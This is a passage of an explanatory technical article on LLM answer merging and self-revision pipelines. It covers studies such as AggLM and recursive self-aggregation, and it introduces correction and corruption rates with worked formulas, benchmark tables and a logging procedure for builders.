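Training on 40,000 maths problems might also have made the model better at maths, which could have raised the merged score even if merging didn't improve. Zhao and colleagues don't report AggLM's accuracy when it answers directly. The closest evidence comes from a version they trained on both direct answering and merging. On AIME25, its direct answers improved from 35.7% to 38.9% and its merged answers from 44.9% to 49.4%. Across all four competitions, the average gain was 1.3 points for direct answers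 and 4.2 for merged ones. So better maths may account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

### Right answers from wrong drafts

All of AggLM's scores in the table above are below pass@8, so a very good method for choosing one of the drafts could have matched them. In one other test, with drafts that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without reasoning first, AggLM scored slightly above pass@8 (17.0% against 16.1% on the 2024 HMMT). But AggLM itself reasons before it answers, so it may have solved a few of those problems from scratch. Zhao and colleagues show one case in which the merged answer was right although every draft was wrong. The drafts' answers to a geometry problem included 15, 28 and 508. The model worked out 510, expressed doubt because no draft had that answer, and gave it anyway. That looks at least as much like solving the problem again as like combining the drafts, and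 they don't report how often such cases occur.

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B each merge eight of its own drafts for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On about 1% of the 500 problems, or about five, the merged answer was right even though all eight drafts were wrong. If all eight drafts were wrong on 10% of the problems, for example, merging would have answered a tenth of those correctly.

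One of the rescued problems starts with a division of complex numbers:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{137} + 2i}{\frac{1}{137}} = 1 + 274i$$

One draft's answer was $(1 + 274i)/137$ and another's was $\frac{1}{137} + 274i$. As in the bakery problem, the drafts used a sound method but made arithmetic errors in different places. The merged solution avoided these errors.

Jayalath and colleagues left the question out of the merging prompt, partly to keep the model from just answering it again. The drafts may have restated enough of the question for the model to do so anyway. Qwen's scores are better evidence that the drafts mattered. It gained almost nothing from a single draft (80% against 79%), but with eight drafts it reached 85%, against 81% for majority vote.

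Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, studied the case where every draft is wrong. They deliberately assembled sets of eight wrong drafts for ten maths and science benchmarks, so their results don't measure how often such sets occur. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before merging still got 19.6% right on average. That is much more than 1%, but the same model averaged 46.7% with no drafts, so many of its correct answers were probably fresh solutions. A merger trained with reinforcement learning, as AggLM was, did worse, at 14.2%. It may have learned to trust its drafts, which helps only when one of them is right.

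Wu and colleagues' own method briefly trains a small set of extra parameters on the drafts, then has the adapted model answer with only the question in the prompt. With the 4B model, this averaged 40.8%, far better than the other ways of merging but still a few points below answering without drafts.

If synthesis is this rare, a merger must help on maths problems mostly by choosing well among the drafts, and a builder could train for that directly. One way is *generative selection*, in which a model is trained to read all the drafts together and name the best, whereas an ordinary best-of-N scorer rates each one alone. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) prompted small Qwen2.5 models for "one correct answer from the proposed candidates" and trained them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one in the right format.

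Given five drafts from a 7B model, the 3B chooser averaged 56.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for majority vote. At least one draft was right on 59.7% of questions, which sets the ceiling for any chooser, so the 3B model closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between majority vote and that ceiling. AggLM closed about a quarter of the corresponding gap on AIME25, though with different drafts and harder problems. Training was essential here too, since an untrained 7B model doing the same job scored 43.8%, below majority vote.

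Qi and colleagues then compared the chooser's answers with the drafts. In this analysis, the chooser answered 79.2% of MATH problems correctly. On 75.6% of the problems it copied a correct answer from a draft, and on the other 3.6% its correct answer seemed to be new. When they read the "new" answers, they found that in most cases the drafts' answers were in a format the checking program couldn't extract. The trained models also stopped writing out any real reasoning before they answered, and a version without the reasoning step was only slightly worse. These models were choosing an answer rather than reworking the drafts, as the prompt had told them to. The result shows how accurate choosing can be, but it doesn't rule out that a merger with a freer prompt would synthesize.

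For a closer comparison, Jayalath and colleagues had each model pick the best of its own eight drafts. On MATH-500, merging beat picking by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, but lost by 1 for Llama, with standard errors of about 2 points on each score. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for merging, which erase its lead for Qwen. On HealthBench, where GPT-4o grades medical conversations against doctors' checklists, merging led by 3 to 5 points in one table and by 0 to 2 using the other's figures. The case for merging is a little stronger there, as one would expect when each draft can add something the checklist rewards.

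### Merging in rounds

One merge can read only as many drafts as the model can handle at once. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, get around this by merging small groups again and again:

1. The model writes $N$ drafts of an answer.
2. For each of $N$ new places, a program picks $K$ of the drafts at random.
3. The model merges each group of $K$ into a new solution, which gives $N$ new drafts.
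4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for $T$ rounds, and the program returns a random member of the last batch.

The usual settings were $N = 16$, $K = 4$ and $T = 10$, which took about 160 model calls per question. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Calls per answer | AIME25 | HMMT25 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
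|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| One merge of four drafts | 5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Revising one draft ten times | about 10 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | n/a | 48.2 |
| Ten rounds of merging | about 160 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

With the same number of calls, repeated merging beats voting by 12.6 points on HMMT25 and 4.9 on AIME25, but does slightly worse on multiple choice. It also works on programs, which voting can't handle because two correct programs are rarely identical. Five calls bring 12.6 of the 29.3 points gained over a single draft on AIME25, but only 2.3 of the 7.1 on LiveCodeBench.

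Venkatraman and colleagues also tracked the drafts from round to round. On the maths tasks, the share of questions with at least one right draft in the batch stayed about level, while the average accuracy of the drafts rose towards it. On LiveCodeBench, that share fell by 6 to 8%. The merges mostly spread a right answer that was already in the batch to the other drafts. If they had often made right answers out of wrong ones, the share should have risen.

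The batch size $N$ is therefore the setting that limits the final result. A larger batch is more likely to contain a correct draft, but that draft then needs more rounds or larger groups to spread through the batch. When few rounds are available, a small batch works better.

Ordinary training can make a model worse at merging drafts. In one experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer problems directly scored lower after ten rounds of merging than the original model did on four of five tasks. Adding merging prompts to the training data fixed this. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on direct answers should therefore retest how well it merges drafts.

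In parallel-distill-refine, the method of *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several drafts at once, condenses them into a short summary with a fixed maximum length, and writes the next batch from the question and that summary. The last round has a single draft, which is the answer. The summary can record where the drafts agree, where they conflict and what is still unsolved, or it can be the best few drafts.

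On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain of reasoning, 81.5% when it revised one draft repeatedly, and 86.7% with parallel-distill-refine. The material passed on from the drafts made a big difference for this model. On the 2025 AIME, at the largest budget, it scored 83.5% when given a written summary of all the drafts and 72.1% when given two random drafts. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers passed on only wrong drafts.

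The three o3-mini scores are for equal waiting time, which Madaan and colleagues estimate by counting only the tokens on the path to the final answer. This measure leaves out drafts that run in parallel and don't end up on that path, though the builder still pays for them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they also compared total tokens. Parallel-distill-refine reached 90.6% with 442,000 tokens, 172,000 of them in sequence, while revising a single draft for 17 rounds reached 90.4% with 442,000 tokens, all in sequence. Merging cut the estimated wait by a factor of about 2.6 without lowering the cost. Over all the settings they tried with Gemini, revising one draft gave the best accuracy for a given total of tokens.

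### How many drafts, and from which model

Before building a merger, it helps to sample eight drafts for each of about a hundred questions with known answers. The room for improvement is roughly the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the share of questions with at least one correct draft. On AIME25, this gap was 15.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.8 for Qwen3-8B. If the gap is only a point or two, merging is unlikely to be worth the effort on questions of this kind, because its accuracy rarely exceeds that share.

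Most of the gain comes from the first few drafts. In Wang and colleagues' test with one drafting model, the score was 47.8% with one draft, 54.5% with two and 56.7% with six. In recursive self-aggregation, the biggest gain came from merging two drafts instead of revising one, and groups of more than three added little on most tasks. Too many drafts can make results worse. Qi and colleagues' chooser got worse with 20, and when Li and colleagues went from 6 to 30, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Four to eight drafts is a sensible starting range, and larger sets are better split into groups.

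At first, all drafts should come from the best available drafter. A second model is worth adding if it is about as good. After Li and colleagues merged 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on MMLU-redux, adding the equally good Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised accuracy by about 2 points, but adding a model that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. This is a reason to doubt that adding the insurer's two cheap general models would help, unless a test shows that they come close to the specialist.

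Merging drafts adds few tokens to those already written. On AIME25, Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 10,600 tokens for each draft and AggLM wrote about 3,200 for each merged answer, so merging eight drafts added less than 4% to the tokens written. Anyone who already generates eight drafts and takes a vote can try merging the same drafts with little extra generation.

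## Counting what the second pass fixes and what it breaks

Suppose a merging model raises accuracy from 70% to 75% on a hundred questions. It may have fixed five wrong answers and broken none, or fixed twenty and broken fifteen. In the second case, more than a fifth of the answers that started out right are now wrong, and preventing this could add up to fifteen more points.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) counts the answers the second pass fixes separately from those it breaks. This requires the result for each question before and after the second pass, which any builder with an answer key can record.

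### The four cells

Every question falls into one of four cells:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Stays right | Broken |
| **Wrong before** | Fixed | Stays wrong |

The *correction rate* $c$ is the share of initially wrong answers that the second pass fixes, and the *corruption rate* $\gamma$ is the share of initially right answers that it breaks:

$$c = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{fixed} + \text{stays wrong}} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{broken}}{\text{broken} + \text{stays right}}$$

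Let $p_0$ be accuracy before the second pass and $p_1$ accuracy after it. The answers that are right at the end are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the second pass fixed:

$$p_1 = p_0(1-\gamma) + (1-p_0)c$$

Subtracting $p_0$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

$$p_1 - p_0 = (1-p_0)c - p_0\gamma$$

This identity follows from counting, so it holds exactly for any set of questions with both results recorded. The two rates have several names in the literature. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them recovery and harm. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) uses "beneficial" and "harmful" revision for models that see other models' answers. Liu and Meng, who derived the identity independently of Reitich, use "error correction" and "error introduction".

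### Two models and 500 problems

Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first answered alone, then solved the same problems again with the other model's worked solution in its prompt.

| | Mistral's solution shown to Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2's solution shown to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 305 | 163 |
| Fixed | 32 | 263 |
| Broken | 114 | 10 |
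| Stays wrong | 49 | 64 |
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |
| Correction rate $c$ | 32/81 = 39.5% | 263/327 = 80.4% |
| Corruption rate $\gamma$ | 114/419 = 27.2% | 10/173 = 5.8% |

For the first column, the identity gives $0.162 \times 0.395 - 0.838 \times 0.272 = -0.164$, which is the drop of 16.4 points. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed about two in five of its own errors, but it had only 81 to fix. It also lost more than a quarter of its 419 right answers.

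The gain of 50.6 points in the second column is so large because the "before" is Mistral's own answer. Llama 3.2, the stronger model, scored 83.8% alone, and the pair beat that by 1.4 points, or seven problems.

A draft-and-refine pipeline's revised answers can be compared with the drafts or with the refiner's direct answers, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of GPT-4o-mini's science answers were better than the drafts but not better than Gemini's direct answers. A builder should fill in the four cells for both comparisons.

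### The break-even point

The second pass improves accuracy when $(1-p_0)c$ is larger than $p_0\gamma$. If there is at least some corruption, and the baseline is below 100%, dividing both sides gives

$$\frac{c}{\gamma} > \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The right side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At a baseline of 75% it is 3, so the correction rate has to be more than three times the corruption rate. At 95% it is 19. Since the correction rate $c$ can't exceed 1, a refiner that breaks more than one in nineteen right answers (5.3%) will lower a 95% baseline even if it fixes every error.

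Take an invented refiner with $c = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, and give it 1,000 questions:

| Baseline | Right before | Wrong before | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 60 | 16 | 84.4% |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | 15 | 19 | 94.6% |

The ratio $c/\gamma$ is 15, so this refiner breaks even when the drafts contain fifteen right answers for each wrong one, a baseline accuracy of 93.75%. It could pass a pilot with a weak drafter and then lower accuracy after someone upgrades the drafter, even if the refiner stays the same.

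Zhang's data contain a real pair of cases like this. In both, a model revised its own answers with no outside information. Llama-3.1-8B worked on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage. Each fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers. The small model broke 19.1% of its right answers and gained 25.5 points. The large one broke only 5.4% and lost 1.1 points, because it had been right on 89.3% of the questions, compared with 17.4% for the small model. In counts, the small model fixed 381 and broke 44, and the large one fixed 122 and broke 159. (A score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths, so some of its 381 corrections may be answers that the first call failed to finish or format.)

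The condition also helps interpret other people's claims. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that its correction method, in which the model checks its own work, "fixes more than it breaks", on the grounds that it corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially right ones. But those percentages are shares of two different groups. The first rate is 2.8 times the second, so at the same rates the method would lower accuracy on any task where the model already got more than about 73% of answers right.

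### Repeating the second pass

If the refiner revises its own last answer again and again, and the two rates stay the same, the accuracy after each round follows from the accuracy before it:

$$p_{t+1} = c + (1-c-\gamma)\,p_t$$

Accuracy stops changing when $p_{t+1} = p_t$. Solving for that level gives

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to $p^*$ by $1-c-\gamma$, so after $t$ rounds

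$$p_t = p^* - (1-c-\gamma)^t\,(p^* - p_0)$$

For the invented refiner, $p^*$ is $0.30/0.32$, or 93.75%. This is also its break-even baseline, because a round raises accuracy below that level and lowers it above. Starting from 80%, accuracy rises to 84.4%, 87.4% and then 89.4% over three rounds, while starting from 95%, it falls towards 93.75%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the real ones. For Llama3-8B, they also varied initial accuracy from 0% to 100% by planting right and wrong first answers, and accuracy always ended up at the same level. They call this level an upper bound, but that fits only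 a model that starts below it, since the runs that started at 100% fell to the same level.

Their setup favored constant rates, because the prompt only asked the question again and the model saw its latest answer, not the whole history. Even so, we have reason to expect $c$ to fall over the rounds, because the easy errors get fixed first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, with a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 and no chance of fixing the other 50. The first round fixes about 30, so $c$ is 30%. That leaves 70 wrong answers, of which 20 are fixable. The second round fixes about 12 of those, so $c$ drops to 17%, although the model's chance of fixing each answer hasn't changed.

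Measurements from other setups do show the rates changing between rounds. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped improving, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper attributes this difference to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

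Corruption can also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that models got worse at recognizing right answers the longer those answers stayed in the loop. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that in open-ended generation, the first few rounds fixed errors and later ones broke more and more right answers, while in multiple choice, models seldom changed their answers. Accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds on both kinds of task.

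If the rates are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy can't rise and then fall. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked after the second correction and dipped slightly after the third, though a dip that small could be noise. The smaller Qwen3-4B was still improving at round three. Both models made most of their gains in the first correction. So $p^*$ is a rough forecast, and a builder who wants three rounds should measure all three.

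Chaining two different operations raises the same problem. Reitich had Mistral answer after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, then had Qwen 2.5 check the answer and replace it if it seemed wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step on two samples of problems and combined them to forecast final accuracy on a third. The forecast was too high by 12.1 points for pairs of linear equations and 10.7 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

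### What changes the rates

The values of $c$ and $\gamma$ depend on the refiner and also on the conditions it works under, including whose mistakes it has to fix. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) gave GPT-4 wrong solutions to competition maths problems. GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of those by LLaMA-2-70B, a much weaker model, and only 8.0% of its own. The weaker model probably failed on many problems that were easy for GPT-4, whereas GPT-4's own errors came from problems that were hard for it. A high correction rate on a weak drafter's errors therefore doesn't imply a high rate on a strong drafter's.

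The rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones also tend to move together. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that prompts that made a model keep more of its right answers also made it fix fewer wrong ones. A builder who tries a sterner prompt therefore needs to check both counts, because the extra fixes may come with more right answers broken.

The order of the candidates also matters. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Reitich used the first answer as the baseline, then shuffled the four answers and repeated the call with nothing else changed. The rates here are slightly smoothed estimates.

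| | First answer shown first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Picks whichever answer comes first | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Picks the original first answer | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Correction rate $c$ | 25.5% | 34.9% |
| Corruption rate $\gamma$ | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| Accuracy of the pick | 79.5% | 77.0% |

The drop in accuracy is only five problems and could be chance, but the change in the rates is more informative. Much of the low corruption rate of 1.7% came from Qwen's preference for whatever was at the top of the list, rather than from careful judgment. That preference favored the original answer whether it was right or wrong. Shuffling the candidates lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3% on the 81 problems where they differed but none improved on the original answer. It raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3% on the 28 problems where the original answer was wrong and a right one was available.

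Shuffling the drafts is still the better default when there is no reason to favor one. If one drafter is known to be more accurate than the others, putting its draft first might protect its right answers but also lead to fewer corrections.

Extra material in the prompt can also lead a model to break correct programs during revision. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 short Python tasks, kept the 357 that passed their tests, and asked the same model to revise them. The model broke 28 (7.8%) when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 (28.0%) when it also included helper material written by Mistral. 83 programs failed only with the helper material, and 11 failed only without it.

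All 357 programs worked at the start, so there was nothing to correct and the experiment can't show whether the helper material was worth including. By the identity, it would be worth including only if revision with it fixed at least 73 more of the other 603 programs, which had failed, than plain revision does. That is possible, but it is a lot to expect of help from a model that was wrong twice as often as it was right in the arithmetic test.

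Even with the models and prompts fixed, a different mix of questions can change the overall rates. Reitich sorted the arithmetic problems into five depths by how many operations were nested inside one another, then used rates from two samples to predict Mistral's accuracy with Llama 3.2's help on a third. With equal numbers of problems at each depth, predictions from one overall pair of rates and from separate rates for each depth were both off by 0.8 points on average. When the test consisted of a single depth, predictions from the overall rates were off by 7.1 points and those from the separate rates by 3.8. The overall rates had looked accurate mainly because errors at different depths cancelled out.

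With reliable rates for each group of problems, a builder can run the second pass only where it helps. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, the measured rates predicted a loss at all five depths, so the rule never used those solutions. This avoided an average loss of 20.1 points on new problems. The approach worked much less well on GSM8K, whose problems aren't labelled by depth. Reitich tried six visible features there, such as the question's length and how many figures it contained. The most useful was the number of sentences, which predicted a loss on problems with six or more. But Reitich chose it after seeing the results for all six features, and only 134 problems were that long, so the rule needs a test on new data.

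### What published totals hide

Most papers report accuracy before and after revision and nothing about individual answers. Those totals still limit what can have happened. If $n_0$ of $N$ answers were right before and $n_1$ after, then

$$\max(0,\; n_1 - n_0) \;\le\; \text{fixed} \;\le\; \min(N - n_0,\; n_1)$$

and the number broken is the number fixed minus $(n_1 - n_0)$.

Reitich applies this reasoning to a result from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own work once. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 fixed between zero and nine of them. It broke eight more than it fixed, which means between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

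These extremes call for different decisions. If GPT-4 fixed nothing, the review was useless and a builder should drop it. If it fixed all nine, it was excellent at repairing errors but needed something to stop it from changing right answers.

The missing counts also affect whether chance could explain the drop of eight. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results, compares the difference between the two counts with the square root of their sum. With 8 broken and none fixed, the difference is 2.8 times that square root, which is unlikely to be chance. With 17 broken and 9 fixed, it is only 1.6 times, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

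Sometimes the rules of an experiment let us work out how many answers the revision fixed and broke. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only answers already known to be wrong, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. GPT-4 couldn't break a correct answer under that rule, so it must have fixed exactly four of the nine wrong ones.

The bounds are tighter when accuracy changes a lot. GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right on 66 of 198 science questions, and Gemini 3 Flash's revisions were right on 173. Given those totals, Gemini must have fixed at least 107 of the 132 wrong drafts and broken at most 25 of the 66 right ones.

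### Keeping a log

All of this guesswork is avoidable if the builder keeps the individual results. A log for a draft-and-refine pipeline needs only a few steps:

1. Choose questions like those the pipeline will face, and fix a yes-or-no scoring rule before running anything. The rule can be a matching answer, a passed test or a set score on a checklist.
2. For every question, save the draft, the refiner's direct answer and the final answer. Record the question type, the prompt, the model versions and the order of any drafts.
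3. Score all three with the same rule. If the second pass only gives a verdict on the draft, keep it out of this count, because a verdict shows how well the model judges and not whether the user gets a right answer.
4. Flag every answer that the scoring program couldn't read and every one that hit a length limit. Count them as wrong, but keep the flag.
5. Fill in the four cells twice, from draft to final answer and from direct answer to final answer. Report the counts next to the rates, for each question type as well as overall.
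6. Sample the direct answer a second time and count the changes between the two samples. This shows how many fixes and breaks come from sampling alone.
7. Check the rates on new questions before relying on them, and measure again after any change to the drafter, the prompt or the kind of question.

Zhang's records show why step 4 matters. One model, OLMo-3-7B, got the same 533 GSM8K answers right before and after revision. In 432 cases, however, the software had kept the model's answer by default, without the model explicitly deciding to keep it. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed 27 answers and broke 31, but 650 of its 1,319 first attempts and 546 of its revisions hit the limit on reasoning length, so it often had to answer before it had finished reasoning.

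The number of questions to log depends on the baseline, because $c$ is estimated only from the answers that were wrong at the start. If the true correction rate is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 points with a hundred wrong answers and about 15 points with nine. Collecting a hundred wrong answers takes 500 questions at a baseline of 80% and 2,000 at 95%.

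## Telling revision apart from solving the problem afresh

A refiner can correct a wrong draft by revising it or by solving the problem afresh, and the number of corrected answers doesn't show which it did. When Gemini 3 Flash revised GPT-4o-mini's answers to the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, it corrected 110 of the 132 wrong drafts (83%) and changed only 3 of the 66 right ones to wrong answers. When it answered the questions without seeing any draft, it got 114 of the 132 that GPT-4o-mini had missed right.

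### Four conditions and three effects

Ning and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They measured accuracy on the same questions under four conditions:

1. **Draft alone.** The drafter answers the question.
2. **Revision.** The refiner reads the question and that draft, and follows a review prompt.
3. **Direct answer.** The refiner gets only the question, in the same prompt the drafter had.
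4. **Null draft.** The refiner gets the review prompt again, but with a placeholder instead of the draft.

Write $a$ for the accuracy in each condition. The total gain is $a_{\text{revision}} - a_{\text{draft}}$. Adding and subtracting the other two accuracies splits it into three parts:

$$a_{\text{revision}} - a_{\text{draft}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{direct}} - a_{\text{draft}})}_{\text{re-solving}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{null}} - a_{\text{direct}})}_{\text{scaffold}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{revision}} - a_{\text{null}})}_{\text{content}}$$

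The *re-solving effect* is how much better the refiner does than the drafter when each works alone. The *scaffold effect* is how much the refiner improves when it is given an empty placeholder draft to review. The *content effect* is how much it improves further when the real draft replaces the placeholder, and it is negative if the refiner does better with the placeholder.

For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, the drafts had 66 right answers. There were 173 after revision, 178 when answering directly and 179 with null drafts. The total gain of 107 is therefore the sum of 112 from re-solving (178 − 66), 1 from the scaffold (179 − 178) and −6 from the drafts' content (173 − 179).

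The null draft has to look like a draft without helping to answer the question. For multiple choice, it has the same three lines as a real one. The first reason reads "This answer considers several possibilities but does not address the current question", and the second "The reasoning pattern is generic and may not be relevant here". The answer is a letter from A to D, which a fixed rule derives from the text of the question so that each letter comes up about equally often. For programming problems, the null draft is Python code that runs but does nothing, either an empty function (with the required name if the problem gives one) or an empty `main()` and a call to it. A comment in the code reads "structure only; not related to the current task".

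These placeholders are not completely neutral. On a four-choice question, the placeholder's letter is right about a quarter of the time. The placeholder text also states that it is irrelevant, which gives the refiner a cue to ignore it that a wrong draft lacks. The content effect therefore measures the difference between a plausible draft and a placeholder marked as irrelevant, which includes a little more than the information in the draft.

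### Results on multiple choice

Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote drafts for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini wrote drafts for Gemini 3 Flash. They used GPQA, 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Refiner | Draft alone | Revision | Direct answer | Null draft |
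|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |

The next table gives the three effects in percentage points. The $p$-values come from McNemar's test, and each is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work.

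| Questions | Refiner | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | +14.6 (p < 0.001) | −1.5 (p = 0.66) | +4.5 (p = 0.095) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | +56.6 (p < 0.001) | +0.5 (p = 1.00) | −3.0 (p = 0.18) |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | +4.9 (p = 0.041) | +0.9 (p = 0.70) | +1.8 (p = 0.43) |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | +30.4 (p < 0.001) | −1.8 (p = 0.42) | −2.4 (p = 0.25) |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | +10.5 (p < 0.001) | +25.9 (p < 0.001) | −3.1 (p = 0.003) |
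| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.6 (p < 0.001) | +42.9 (p < 0.001) | −7.9 (p < 0.001) |

Re-solving accounts for most of the gain on both sets of multiple-choice questions, and for Gemini the gain from re-solving is larger than the total gain. None of the scaffold or content effects on these questions is significant.

Gemini may still have used the drafts, repairing some of them on questions it could also have solved alone. Whether it repaired the drafts or solved the questions afresh hardly matters to someone building a pipeline, because only 5 of its 110 fixes on GPQA were on questions it got wrong when answering directly.

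GPT-5-mini's content effect of +4.5 points was not significant, but with only 198 questions, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about nine points. GPT-4o-mini's drafts were also a poor test of whether drafts can help, because they scored 33.3% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%.

Someone building a pipeline mostly wants to know whether revision beats the direct answer, and none of the three effects measures that by itself. It can be calculated, though, because Ning and colleagues published how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred across the four conditions. On GPQA, Gemini got 5 questions right only with the draft and 10 right only without it. On HLE, the counts were 33 and 52. Neither difference is significant alone (p = 0.30 and 0.051), but the difference between the combined counts, 38 and 62, is (p = 0.02), so GPT-4o-mini's drafts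 probably lowered Gemini's accuracy somewhat.

GPT-5-mini's results lean the other way. Over both sets, it got 51 questions right only with Flash Lite's draft and 33 only without it (p = 0.06). Flash Lite was much closer to its refiner in ability than GPT-4o-mini was, so its drafts could help more. This is the best evidence in the data that a weaker model's draft can be worth reading, but it is weak evidence.

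*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (October 2026) found losses even with a smaller gap between the models. Qwen3-8B scored 6.8 points lower when reviewing Llama-3.1-8B's maths answers than when working alone, and 7.8 points lower when reviewing Llama-3.2-3B's answers to knowledge questions. Removing the prompt's instruction about retaining the draft's answer did not eliminate the losses, which became 9.2 points in maths and 5.4 on knowledge questions. Letting the reviewer reason at length first helped in the maths case, where Qwen3-8B kept 93% of a set of 270 answers, compared with 77% without the extra reasoning.

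### Results on programming

The drafts hurt both refiners' results on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini wrote working programs for 33 more problems when given an empty placeholder instead of a real draft, and Gemini did so for 83 more.

Wrong drafts account for almost all of this difference. When Flash Lite's program was wrong, GPT-5-mini succeeded 31 times with the real draft but not the placeholder, and 66 times with the placeholder but not the real draft. When the program was right, the counts were 12 and 10, so a correct draft was barely more useful to GPT-5-mini than the placeholder. Ning and colleagues suggest that the refiner keeps a bad draft's structure, such as how the draft reads its input.

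They also report that the harm grows with difficulty, again for GPT-5-mini:

| Difficulty | Problems | Draft alone | Revision | Direct answer | Null draft | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 322 | 69.3 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 94.7 | −0.6 |
| Medium | 382 | 47.1 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 89.5 | −3.4 |
| Hard | 350 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 42.3 | 77.1 | −5.1 |

Part of this trend is arithmetic, because the refiner fails so rarely on easy problems that a draft can't do much damage. Real drafts raised the number of failures from 17 to 19 (12%) on easy problems, from 40 to 53 (33%) on medium ones and from 80 to 98 (23%) on hard ones, so the proportional increase was largest on medium problems.

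### Is the scaffold effect real?

The largest effect in the experiment, and the hardest to believe, is that an empty function raised Gemini's accuracy on programming problems from 43.1% to 86.0%. Ning and colleagues think that text that looks like code turns the task into completing and repairing a program, which helps the model produce code that runs.

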